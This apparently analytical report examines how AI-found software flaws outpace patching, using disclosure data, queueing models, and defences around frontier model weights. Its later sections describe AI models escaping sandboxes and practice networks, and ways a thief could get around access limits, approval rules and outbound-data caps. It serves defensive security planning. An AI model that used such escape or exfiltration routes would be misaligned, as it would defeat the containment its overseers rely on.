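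Counts at every stage from discovery to installation would show which steps slow a fix down. Project Glasswing comes closest to providing them. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source developers search critical software with Claude Mythos Preview before any wider release of the model. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. The counts below are from Anthropic (2026), as of 2 November.

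| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The biggest drop comes at the first step, human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. Outside companies had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates. They confirmed 94.2% of those, so the other 83% probably include many real flaws. The reviewed candidates may not be typical, though, because Anthropic puts the most severe first.

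Confirmed flaws then wait again to be reported to maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, and only 1,862 came through the review. As many as 4,100 confirmed findings had therefore not reached maintainers, although some were duplicates of earlier reports. Better patch-writing doesn't help with a flaw until the maintainer hears about it.

Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. On 22 May, the figure was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Many of the reports were recent, so the 12% will rise even if maintainers work no faster. However, "patched" only means that maintainers have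 released a fix, and nobody knows how many users have installed it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Anthropic's own count of fixes is 629, and Cornelißen traced the difference to how each defines a fix. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's number is the better measure of repairs, but VulnCheck's is a useful warning that the ledger lags behind them.

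VulnCheck's point about duplicates is stronger. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in early September and about 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Some of the jump may come from Anthropic updating the ledger in occasional large batches. Even so, if someone else has already reported a flaw, an attacker might have found it too.

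Sending reports without checking them first moves the work to the maintainers. Anthropic's OSS Scanner does this for projects that opt in (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026), because the company could not check its findings fast enough (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). By November, the maintainers of curl, which transfers data for a vast number of other programs, had decided 25 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. They rejected 19 and confirmed 6, all of low severity. That 24% confirmation rate is far below the 94.2% from outside reviewers, though curl is heavily examined and may be unusual.

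For comparison, Cornelißen's own AI-assisted search checks every finding and attaches proof before a maintainer sees it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is judging his own work, and a project can handle eight reports, the average here, much more easily than hundreds. Still, the result suggests that maintainers fix flaws quickly when someone else has already checked them.

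Most of Glasswing's findings are in its partners' software, and outsiders can't see what happens to those findings. The Hacker News reported that partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. There is no matching count of fixes. Jay Chaudhry, who runs the security company Zscaler, told CyberScoop that Mythos found serious flaws in Zscaler's applications. He said, "There aren't enough resources and cycles to fix all those".

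### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

Whoever finds a flaw must decide how long to wait for a fix before telling the public, and the usual deadline has been 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The new deadlines apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. Flaws already under attack keep a seven-day limit, and fixes that need a long time, such as those for critical infrastructure, can have a separate schedule. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, down from 45.

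Anthropic's two reasons are that models can now help write fixes and that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company says it is seeing more of this rediscovery but gives no rate.

The new deadline helps if it makes suppliers work faster, but otherwise it can give attackers more time. Suppose a supplier needs 60 days to fix a flaw and owners install the fix 10 days later. With a 90-day deadline, the flaw stays private until the fix is released on day 60, and an attacker who needs one day to exploit it has from day 61 to day 70, or 9 days. With a 30-day deadline and no change in the supplier's speed, the same attacker has from day 31 to day 70, or 39 days. But if the attacker had already learned of the flaw from another party's model on day 15, they would have 55 days under either deadline, and early disclosure would at least let owners switch off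 the affected feature.

With shorter disclosure deadlines, a lab will have less time between learning that a product is vulnerable and seeing attacks on it. It will also learn of some vulnerabilities before a fix is available.

### Which delays a lab controls

Some of the flaws disclosed in October 2026, which Lambert called "Black October", were in software that companies use to confine untrusted programs. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes two flaws in Wasmtime, which runs small programs inside a sandbox. Both could let a malicious program escape, one of them only on computers with ARM64 processors. Wasmtime's developers had fixed both. A lab that ran AI-written code in Wasmtime would have depended on those developers for the fixes, but could have decided how quickly to install them.

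| Kind of software | What the lab controls | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Its own code | All six steps | Nothing |
| Open-source software | Installing, and writing a fix itself if it must | The maintainers' official fix |
| Commercial software and network devices | Testing and installing | The supplier's fix |
| Cloud services | Its own settings | The provider, for every step |

A lab can fix flaws fastest in its own code. *AI thinks different* (Birchler, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is nearly 30 times the 629 open-source flaws that maintainers had patched after Anthropic reported them. The comparison is loose, since an "issue" can be as minor as a wrong setting, and Amodei did not say how long the fixes took or how many issues remain. But the difference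 fits the idea that fixes come faster when one organisation controls every step.

When a flaw is in open-source software, the lab can wait for the maintainers to fix it, or have a model write a fix and run its own modified version. Running its own version removes most of the wait, but the lab then has to reapply its change to each new release and bear the consequences if the fix is wrong. This approach makes most sense for a few components close to the model weights.

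A lab usually can't change the code in a firewall or VPN gateway. Security and other edge devices accounted for 14% of the flaws that attackers exploited in Google's 2026 data, according to Greig. Until the vendor releases a fix, the lab can at best switch off the affected function, disconnect the device or use a temporary shield. Cisco sells a shield that blocks attacks on a known flaw until the next maintenance period, but a Cisco manager told CyberScoop that some customers may be tempted to treat it as permanent.

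Labs also depend on AI-related software, which few other companies did until recently. Google counted over 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in such software in the first eight months of 2026, according to Markovic. Half were in tools for coordinating AI agents, and 212 were in software that runs models and answers requests, such as vLLM and Ollama. Such programs can run very close to the weights. Many are open source, so a lab could at least fix the flaws itself.

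Even when fixes are ready, there are many to install. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* from November 2026 lists 318 fixes from Atlassian, whose products many companies use to manage software projects, and 204 for Chrome. A Chrome update installs all its fixes together, so the work of installing them grows with the number of updates, not the number of flaws. This is one of the few things about installation that make a large number of discoveries easier to handle.

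### When a faster fix causes an outage

A lab can most easily shorten its own part of the delay by testing fixes less. But an untested fix can stop a service or corrupt its data, and restarting a research cluster interrupts the training runs on it. The damage can also spread to connected systems. CyberScoop reports that when the security company XBOW ran an attack test on one of Moderna's internal applications, a malformed request brought down a group of applications connected to it. A bad patch could cause the same kind of outage.

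Suppose a lab installs 1,000 fixes a year, and 1% of them would break something important if installed without testing. Rushing them all would cause 10 outages. At Google's rate of 0.23%, attackers would only ever exploit about 2 of the 1,000 flaws, so nearly all of the rushed fixes would prevent no attacks.

The lab can do better by rushing only the fixes for high-risk flaws. Judging by Google's ratings, these seem to be about 3% of all flaws, yet they made up 75 of the 141 that attackers exploited. Rushing 30 fixes instead of 1,000 would cover about half of the flaws that attackers go on to use and would cause about one outage every three years. This assumes that the rating is available soon after disclosure.

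A lab should set a lower threshold for installing fixes early on machines that can reach the model weights. An attacker who wants the weights will look for flaws in whatever the lab runs there, including ones that attackers elsewhere ignore. An early fix may cause an outage on those machines, but that would do less harm than the theft of a model.

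## How much fixing capacity must grow

A lab that rushes its most urgent fixes still has to work through the rest, and how long each one waits depends on how many are ahead of it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a condition for keeping up and a rough estimate of how much capacity a lab needs when findings and exploits both come faster.

### When a backlog grows without limit

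Let *a* be the number of findings that arrive each month and μ the number the lab can fix each month, its remediation capacity. If *a* is larger than μ, the backlog of unfixed findings grows by the difference every month. A lab can keep up only if, on average over the long run,

a < μ

Faghani builds his queue of unfixed flaws around this condition. He counts only findings that need action, so false alarms don't add to *a*, although checking them takes time away from fixes. Dividing capacity by current arrivals gives the largest speed-up in discovery that a lab can absorb. A lab that gets 50 findings a month and can fix 60 can absorb a speed-up of 1.2 times. If a better model doubled the findings to 100, the backlog would grow by 40 a month. After a year, 480 findings would be waiting, which is eight months' work.

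If a lab can fix only slightly more vulnerabilities than it finds, fixes will still take a long time. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from finding to fix is 1/(μ − a) months, where μ is the number of vulnerabilities the lab can fix each month and a is the number it finds. A lab that can fix 60 a month takes an average of three days if it finds 50 a month, but a whole month if it finds 59, because with almost no spare capacity it takes very long to clear a random cluster of findings.

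The condition also doesn't account for temporary surges. In the earlier example of software with 1,000 hidden flaws, searching ten times faster raises discoveries from 10 a month to 100 before they fall back towards 10. Any fixing capacity above 10 a month satisfies the condition in the long run, but the backlog can last for years.

| Fixes per month | Largest backlog | Reached after | Cleared after |
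|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 580 | 22 months | 7.5 years |
| 40 | 270 | 11 months | 28 months |
| 60 | 106 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 100 | None | | |

A lab could get through a single surge with temporary help, but repeated surges would require the higher capacity all the time.

### A worked estimate

The numbers in this estimate are invented. It uses the simplest queue, which queueing theorists call M/M/1. Findings arrive at random at a steady average rate, a single team fixes them in order of arrival, and the time each fix takes varies at random around an average. In such a queue, the chance that a finding is still open after *t* months is exp(−(μ − a)t), a standard result that Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) use in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. If an exploit arrives δ months after each finding, the number of findings per month that are still open at that moment is

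a × exp(−(μ − a)δ)

Suppose a lab has 50 findings a month, can fix 60, and faces an exploit half a month after each finding. About 0.34 findings a month, or one every three months, are still open when the exploit arrives. Now suppose AI doubles the number of findings and makes exploits arrive four times faster.

| | Before | Capacity doubled | Capacity raised until risk is as before |
|---|---|---|---|
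| Findings per month (*a*) | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Months until exploit (δ) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Fixes per month (μ) | 60 | 120 | 145.5 |
| Still open when the exploit arrives | 0.34 | 8.2 | 0.34 |

If findings double and the lab doubles its fixing capacity, it still ends up about 24 times worse off. To return to 0.34, it needs capacity for about 146 fixes a month, or 2.4 times what it had.

Solving the formula for μ shows where the extra capacity goes:

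μ = a + ln(a/r)/δ

Here *r* is the number of findings per month that the lab is willing to have open when an exploit arrives. The first term is the capacity needed to fix everything that comes in. The second is headroom, the spare capacity that keeps waits short, which must grow as fast as exploits speed up. In the example, headroom rises from 10 fixes a month to about 46, mostly because exploits come four times faster. If findings had doubled but exploits had not sped up, the lab would have needed capacity for only 111 fixes a month.

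The required multiple is roughly an average of the growth in findings and the speed-up in exploits, weighted by how much of the lab's original capacity went to fixing findings and how much was headroom. Only a sixth was headroom here, so the multiple is closer to two than to four. A lab that started with capacity for 100 fixes and the same 50 findings would need about 3.1 times its original capacity to return to its earlier level of risk, which was far lower than this lab's.

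### Putting measured growth into the formula

Public data can supply the growth rate for findings. *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports the number of entries in the public CVE list, which gives each disclosed vulnerability a number. The list had 39,638 entries from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, or 2.26 times as many. At that growth rate, findings in the example would rise from 50 a month to 113.

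For exploits, suppose δ starts at 15 days and shrinks over a year at one of the three rates used earlier for the growth of models' abilities.

| Exploits speed up | Time to exploit after a year | Fixes needed per month | Multiple of original capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 15 days | 125 | 2.1 |
| 2.8 times (slow case) | 5 days | 146 | 2.4 |
| 5.9 times (central case) | 2.6 days | 181 | 3.0 |
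| 16 times (fast case) | 1 day | 299 | 5.0 |

The first row fits the public record best so far. Lbath and colleagues found that the US agency CISA typically listed a flaw as exploited 2 to 5 days after its CVE entry appeared, and that this delay hardly changed between 2022 and 2026, though they counted only flaws listed within 90 days. Public exploit code also did not appear sooner in 2026. The other rows assume that attackers will start using what models can already do in demonstrations, and that exploits will speed up as fast as models' abilities grow, which nobody has shown.

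The CVE count may also be a poor guide to a particular lab's workload. Six organisations, including GitHub, Oracle, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, issued two thirds of the additional entries, and a lab can install many of their fixes in one update. But the ten-month total doesn't show how quickly the monthly count rose, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. If a lab's findings quadrupled too and exploits sped up as in the central case, the lab would need 4.6 times its original capacity.

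### What the simple queue leaves out

The formula assumes that attackers will exploit every finding, but in Google's 2026 data they exploit 0.23% of disclosed flaws. At that rate, 8.2 open findings a month would lead to an attack on an open flaw about once every four years, and 0.34 to one about once a century. A lab holding valuable weights should expect more frequent attacks. But the lab still needs 2.4 times its capacity to keep its risk constant, because the share exploited cancels out of the comparison as long as it stays the same.

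Real fixing times also vary more than the formula assumes. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long fixes were far more common than an M/M/1 queue allows. A few such fixes can delay every flaw waiting behind them. If the standard deviation of fixing times were three times their average, instead of equal to it, the average time to a fix in the original example would rise from 3 days to 13. The lab would need capacity for about 84 fixes a month, instead of 60, to bring that average back to 3 days.

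Setting priorities works in the other direction. Suppose 3 of the 100 findings a month are high-risk and the team drops everything else when one arrives. They then wait only for each other, and with capacity for 120 practically none would still be open when its exploit arrived. But high-risk flaws were only about half of those that attackers used in 2026, and someone has to recognise them in time. Faghani assumes that triage, the work of checking and ranking findings, gets worse under overload:

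quality = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

*L* is the number of findings divided by the number the triage team can handle, and the formula applies when *L* is above 1. The constant γ sets how much overload lowers quality. If γ is 1 and the team receives twice as many findings as it can handle, quality falls by half, which in his model doubles the danger from every unfixed flaw. A lab short of fixing capacity can get by with good priorities if it has enough people to set them.

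### How real queues have coped

Software companies have increased the number of flaws they fix by more than the worked example requires. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 large organisations in Project Glasswing, such as Microsoft and Cisco. By June 2026 they were disclosing more than four times as many vulnerabilities a month as in 2025. A company usually discloses a flaw in its own product once the fix is ready, so disclosures give a rough count of completed fixes. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026.

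Fixes did not take noticeably longer either. The Zero Day Initiative records when it reported each flaw to the vendor and when the fix came out. Using these dates, Mosk found no slowdown at the Glasswing organisations relative to other vendors, and his data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to fix in the same records stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it is based on only 28 fixes.

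However, these times cover only fixed flaws, so they can stay short while a backlog grows. Mosk points out that Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of them still undisclosed, while access to Mythos Preview added only about 470 disclosures a month. If capacity is short, the backlog is probably among the flaws that companies have found but not yet disclosed.

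Patching data show such a hidden queue more clearly. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) compares two sets of figures on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The security company Qualys reported that the number of cases to fix grew by 78%, while the median time to close one stayed at nine days. Verizon reported that the share of these flaws that organisations had completely fixed fell from 38% to 26% in 2025. If those percentages apply to Qualys's cases, teams completed only about 22% more fixes for 78% more cases.

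In a first-come, first-served queue, such an overload would make every wait longer. The steady nine days suggest that teams instead fix what they can get to quickly and leave the rest. A lab that tracks only its median time to fix could therefore miss the overload. Sistany proposes tracking coverage, the share of confirmed findings that an organisation has fixed by the time it releases a product. He adds that the unfixed remainder tends to contain the hardest problems, such as a badly drawn boundary between two services, because teams clear easy fixes first. The backlog is also a target for theft, because a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws saves an attacker the search, and many companies keep it in the same system as their ordinary tasks.

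Few organisations have published their capacity. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) uses records from a large logistics company, where about 120 people closed 33 security tickets a day in 2019. From April 2020 to early 2025, about 103 people closed 15 a day. Output per person fell by nearly half, but that doesn't prove the staff became less able. A team that keeps up can't close more tickets than arrive, and fewer tickets were open in the later period. The tickets also included requests unrelated to software flaws, such as a wave of lost disk-encryption keys.

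That study estimated capacity from ticket dates alone. Its staffing estimates were within 8% of the company's records. Its estimates of daily output were close in two periods but too high in a short third period, at 33 tickets a day compared with 24 in the records. A lab could use the method on its suppliers, whose staffing it can't see, but should treat the answer as rough.

### When attackers and defenders both speed up

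Yun and colleagues test whether either side gains when AI makes attackers and defenders faster by the same factor. In their model, each flaw stays in a queue until a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. They multiply the arrival rate of flaws, the patching rate and the attack rate by an "AI factor" of four.

| | Exploited flaws per unit of time | Average backlog (% of a reference level) |
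|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.06 | 42 |
| AI factor of 4 on both sides | 8.24 | 42 |
| AI factor of 4 for attackers only | 13.23 | 81 |

When AI makes both attackers and defenders four times as fast, the backlog and the share of flaws that attackers exploit don't change, but there are four times as many successful attacks in a year. The M/M/1 example shows the same pattern. With four times the findings, four times the fixing capacity and exploits coming four times as fast, 1.35 findings a month are still open when their exploit arrives, instead of 0.34. Getting back to 0.34 takes only 5% more capacity, about 251 fixes a month instead of 240. A lab that keeps pace on every rate is therefore close to safe, and the big losses come from falling behind on one of them.

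The absolute numbers in the table are less reliable than the factor of four. Without AI, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch at most 2.5, so in the long run attackers would have to exploit at least 2.5, more than the reported 2.06. The assumption that AI multiplies arrivals is also open to doubt, because if AI only finds existing flaws sooner, arrivals would rise during the surge and then fall back.

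Cosandal and colleagues reach the more alarming result that doubling the abilities of both attackers and defenders can make the expected number of exploits per flaw infinite. In their model, an unpatched flaw attracts attackers, who attract further attackers, and each attacker exploits it once and leaves. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the defenders' headroom for patching. In their example, these rates start at 0.15 for attackers, 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for headroom, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average. Doubling both sides' abilities raises the rates to 0.55, 0.50 and 1.20, so attackers outgrow discovery. A typical flaw is still exploited a finite number of times, but a few stay hidden for so long, and are exploited so many times, that the average becomes infinite.

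This happens because attackers attract newcomers twice as fast but take as long as before to finish an exploit and leave, so their growth rate rises almost fourfold. If AI also doubled the speed at which each attacker finishes, the formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, fewer than the original 34. The example proves that equal improvements can leave a defender much worse off, but not that they are likely to.

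The paper's advice on dividing a budget is more useful. If finding and fixing cost the same per unit of speed, a defender should first buy enough capacity to fix flaws as fast as new ones arrive, then split the rest of the budget equally between speeding up finding and fixing. In the example, this lowers the expected exploits per flaw from 34 to about 30. The gain is small because the original split was already nearly even.

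The size of the backlog also depends on when fixing work is done. When Yun and colleagues let a learning algorithm shift effort between periods in their open-source data without changing the total, the average backlog fell from 268 flaws to 147. A lab could get some of this benefit by moving engineers to security work during a surge in flaws. The paper also reports a larger cut of over 90%, but this comes from a simulation in which defenders could complete a fix every six minutes while fewer than two flaws arrived per day.

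### How unfixed flaws spread through a network

An unfixed flaw on one machine can also endanger the machines connected to it. Faghani simulates 260 connected systems, each with its own queue of unfixed flaws. In every time step, AI-assisted search adds findings and each system's team fixes as many as it can. Attackers may then compromise a system directly or through a compromised neighbour. The chance that a neighbour's compromise spreads is proportional to

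1 − exp(−0.55 × B)

where *B* is the number of unfixed flaws on the system under threat. One unfixed flaw gives 0.42 and five give 0.94, so the first few matter most. A team that cut a backlog from 50 to 25 would hardly slow the spread at all. Faghani also proves that a small outbreak dies out if defenders contain compromised systems faster than they infect others. A larger backlog makes the spread faster, so defenders have to contain systems sooner.

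He then compares doubling fixing capacity to segmenting the network, which he represents by making every connection 60% weaker. In his results for a network dominated by a few hubs, with discovery eight times faster than normal, doubling fixing capacity helps more than segmentation, although according to the abstract segmentation can do more in such networks.

| Defence | Risk score | Size of the cascade | Time steps until 20% compromised |
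|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled fixing capacity | 0.657 | 0.587 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.828 | 0.790 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.623 | 0.548 | 2.4 |

With neither defence, the cascade size was 0.838, so segmentation alone barely helped. Faghani reran the comparison after changing the model, and the abstract may still describe an earlier version.

The formula for spread may explain why faster fixing worked better than segmentation. Doubling fixing capacity left an average of 0.33 unfixed flaws, compared with 0.88 under segmentation alone. Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.17 and 0.38, so faster fixing slowed the spread by more than half, nearly as much as segmentation did. Faster fixing also protected each system against direct attack, which segmentation did not.

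The result is still weak evidence about a real lab. Under every defence, attackers compromised a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within three of the simulation's 70 time steps. Direct attacks therefore probably overwhelmed the network before its connections mattered much. A lab with few exposed machines and a small group of servers holding the weights might benefit far more from segmentation.

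Almost all the inputs to these models are assumptions.

| Estimate | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example with CVE growth | Growth in findings | Starting rates, time to exploit and its speed-up |
| Yun and colleagues, AI factor | Nothing | All rates and the factor of four |
| Yun and colleagues, moving effort | When 4,410 flaws were reported and fixed | That effort can move freely between periods |
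| Cosandal and colleagues | Nothing | All rates |
| Faghani | Nothing | All rates, the network and how compromise spreads |

A lab could replace many of these assumptions with its own data. Faghani suggests estimating fixing capacity from closed tickets, the speed-up in discovery by comparing scans with and without AI, and the strength of connections from who and what can log in where. The rate at which attackers develop exploits is harder to estimate, because a lab has data only on the attacks it detects.

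### Delays that more capacity cannot remove

The M/M/1 queue treats a department as one fast worker, so doubling capacity also halves the time each fix takes. In practice, a lab adds people or agents who work in parallel. They can handle more fixes at once, but a fix that needs three days of testing still takes three days. At the logistics company, many tickets took about seven days in 2019, which Etcibasi and colleagues link to a one-week service target. More staff might not have shortened that time.

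If testing and rollout take at least *m* months for every fix, only δ − m is left for waiting and repair, and the capacity formula becomes

μ = a + ln(a/r)/(δ − m)

Suppose the minimum delay *m* is three days, or 0.1 months. The lab in the worked example would have needed capacity for 62.5 fixes a month at the start. After findings doubled and exploits came four times faster, it would need capacity for about 328, or 5.2 times as much, because only 18 hours would remain between the end of the minimum delay and the exploit. If exploits arrived within three days, all 100 findings would still be unfixed, however many people the lab hired.

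Attackers have already been much faster than that in at least one case. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which someone used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a system for managing printers, and first succeeded in under four hours. If every exploit came that quickly, the worked example would need capacity for about 1,125 fixes a month, nearly 19 times the original, even with no minimum delay.

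Writing patches faster helps only if writing is the slowest step. Suppose a lab can write 60 fixes a month, test 70 and install 80. A model that writes fixes ten times faster raises total capacity only from 60 to 70, because testing becomes the limit. Sistany argues that the expensive steps are usually working out what a change might break, adapting it to older versions, and scheduling releases and upgrades. He acknowledges that nobody has published a breakdown of costs that would settle this.

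Evidence from the Linux kernel supports his view. According to *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026), a review of how kernel bugs get fixed, people still do nearly all the work of reviewing patches and checking that each one removes every instance of a flaw. Automatically generated patches most often fail by fixing a flaw incompletely. Capacity also grows more slowly than the number of maintainers. For illustration, if it grew as the number of maintainers to the power of 0.8, an assumed exponent, 2.4 times the capacity would take three times as many maintainers.

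To shorten the minimum delay, a lab has to change how it releases fixes, for example by running tests in parallel or updating a few machines first and the rest within hours. Each of these changes adds some risk of an outage. When even the fastest safe release takes longer than developing an exploit, the lab needs protection that works before the flaw is fixed.

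## Defences that hold when some flaws remain unfixed, and what they cost

Patching can't protect a lab from a flaw that only an attacker knows about, and it comes too late when someone writes an exploit within hours of disclosure. Even a lab that searches its software thoroughly will miss some flaws, and a thief may need only two or three of them to reach the weights. The lab therefore has to limit what an attacker gains by exploiting each flaw.

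Some defences are obstacles, and more skilled attackers get past more of them, while others set a limit that holds regardless of the attacker's skill. Most real defences combine the two, and the balance largely determines which defences become more expensive as models improve.

### Isolating programs and dividing the network

Isolation confines a program so that an attacker who takes control of it gets little else. A lab needs this most where it runs code that its own models have just written, since usually nobody has checked that code. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three layers that OpenAI puts around research on its frontier models. A sandbox restricts what a model is allowed to do, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates the work from the real machine underneath, and a boundary around the whole cluster cuts it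 off from the internet. An attacker who breaks the sandbox controls a simulated computer that should hold nothing valuable.

Isolation fails when someone finds a way out of every layer, and models are getting better at this. GPT-6 Astra escaped a browser's sandbox in an OpenAI experiment, and either of the two Wasmtime flaws from October 2026 could have let a malicious program out. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models attack its isolation boundaries. This should reveal weak points before another model exploits them, but only those that today's models can find.

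Segmentation limits how far an attacker can move through a network, much as a sandbox limits what a program can reach. If 1,000 machines share one open network, a single stolen login may lead to all of them. If they are split into 20 segments of 50, it may lead to only 50 until the attacker crosses into another segment. But segments have to exchange data, and an attacker may be able to use any connection that allows this. Astra found its way through the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network in every completed run, so ordinary, unmonitored boundaries will not stop a model like it. Segmentation barely helped in Faghani's simulated network, but a lab can do better by putting the servers that hold its model weights where almost nothing else can reach them.

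### Access that expires

A standing privilege is access that a person or program keeps permanently, even when they don't need it. OpenAI cut back such privileges in its research clusters in the summer of 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If an engineer's key to the weight servers works for one hour a week instead of all the time, a thief who steals it at a random moment has a 1 in 168 chance of being able to use it immediately. But a thief can wait for the right hour, and waiting takes an AI agent almost no effort.

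*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level, would also require two people to approve every sensitive operation on the weights. This stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen account, but not an attacker who gets two people to approve a request that looks routine. An attacker who takes over the approval software could also bypass the rule, unless the lab splits a cryptographic key between the approvers so that the software can't act without them.

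### A limit on outbound data

The draft standard puts every system that uses the weights into a "weight enclave", a small network isolated from the rest of the lab. Hardware at the enclave's border then caps the rate at which data can leave. Copying the weights takes

time = size of the weights / outbound rate

For weights of 2 terabytes, an assumed size, the cap makes an enormous difference.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
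|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes per second, a fast data-centre link | 27 minutes |
| 4 megabytes per second | 6 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6 years |

If hardware caps how fast data can leave the enclave, even an attacker who controls every program inside can't get data out faster, unless the hardware also has a flaw or they carry the data out on a disk. But a cap doesn't protect algorithmic insights, and it does little to protect small models. A thief might also compress the weights and accept a slightly worse copy, so a lab should set its cap based on the compressed size.

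The cap also restricts the lab's own work. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second at four bytes per token, they would produce 4 megabytes a second, and a cap high enough to allow that would let a thief copy the weights in six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the models' reasoning inside the enclave, or sending out only results and plans for experiments. If only one token in fifty left the enclave, the cap could be fifty times lower and the theft would take about 290 days.

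### Protecting the weights in hardware

An attacker with administrator access to a server can normally read everything in its memory, which is why a flaw like Copy Fail is so dangerous. The draft standard calls for AI chips whose memory the server can't access, even on an administrator's orders. The chip receives the weights encrypted, decrypts them internally, and encrypts whatever it sends back. It also runs only code with an approved signature. With such chips, an attacker who took over the server would get only encrypted data.

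No chip on sale does all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues add that current designs can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to carry out a theft. Firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order might prevent this, and researchers have demonstrated it on another kind of AI chip. If a flaw is in the chip itself, the lab may be unable to patch it.

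### Less code and safer code

A leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. At OpenBSD's rate of about 5 reported flaws per million lines, a billion lines would contain about 5,000 flaws, while a 50,000-line gateway would have a 78% chance of containing none. Real rates are probably higher, because OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful and the count leaves out unreported flaws. Even so, a small program is the better choice for the border of the weight enclave. Inside the enclave, the lab can remove software it doesn't need, but an operating system and the software that runs the model still amount to millions of lines.

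A lab can also rewrite code in a memory-safe language such as Rust. This blocks common memory errors, including writes past the end of an allocated area, like the one in the encryption routine behind Copy Fail. But low-level code often requires programmers to switch off some of the checks, and Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. People found two critical flaws in Wasmtime, which is written mostly in Rust.

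Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Attackers then can't find the kinds of flaw the proof rules out, however long they search. They can still exploit an error in the specification or a false assumption in the proof, such as that the chip works correctly. Nevo wants the US defence research agency DARPA to expand its work on both methods and make verification usable by organisations without specialists. He doesn't estimate how much either method would reduce a lab's risk.

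### Which costs rise as attackers improve

No lab has published the cost of each measure separately, but what drives the cost is fairly clear in most cases.

| Measure | What the cost depends on | Does it rise with attackers' ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated workloads | Number of workloads, and tests with each new model | Yes |
| Segmentation | Number of borders and permitted connections | Partly, because border software needs retesting |
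| Few standing privileges | How often staff and agents need access | Little |
| Outbound limit | How much output the research needs | No |
| Hardware protection | Years of chip design, mostly paid in advance | Little, until someone breaks the design |
| Less code | Features the lab gives up | No |
| Memory-safe or verified code | Amount of code to rewrite or prove correct | No, and better models may lower it |

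A lab that relied mainly on sandboxes would have to keep spending more to maintain the same protection. Capping outbound data as well would slow its research from the first day, but the slowdown would not grow each time a rival released a better model. This is a strong reason to use the cap, small programs and verified code around the weights, where the lab can accept some inconvenience.

### What several layers are worth

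RAND asks for two independent layers of defence around the weights at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a chance *p* of getting through each layer and must pass all *n* in a single attempt, the chance of success is

pⁿ

The table starts with a 10% chance per layer and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, 10% each | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
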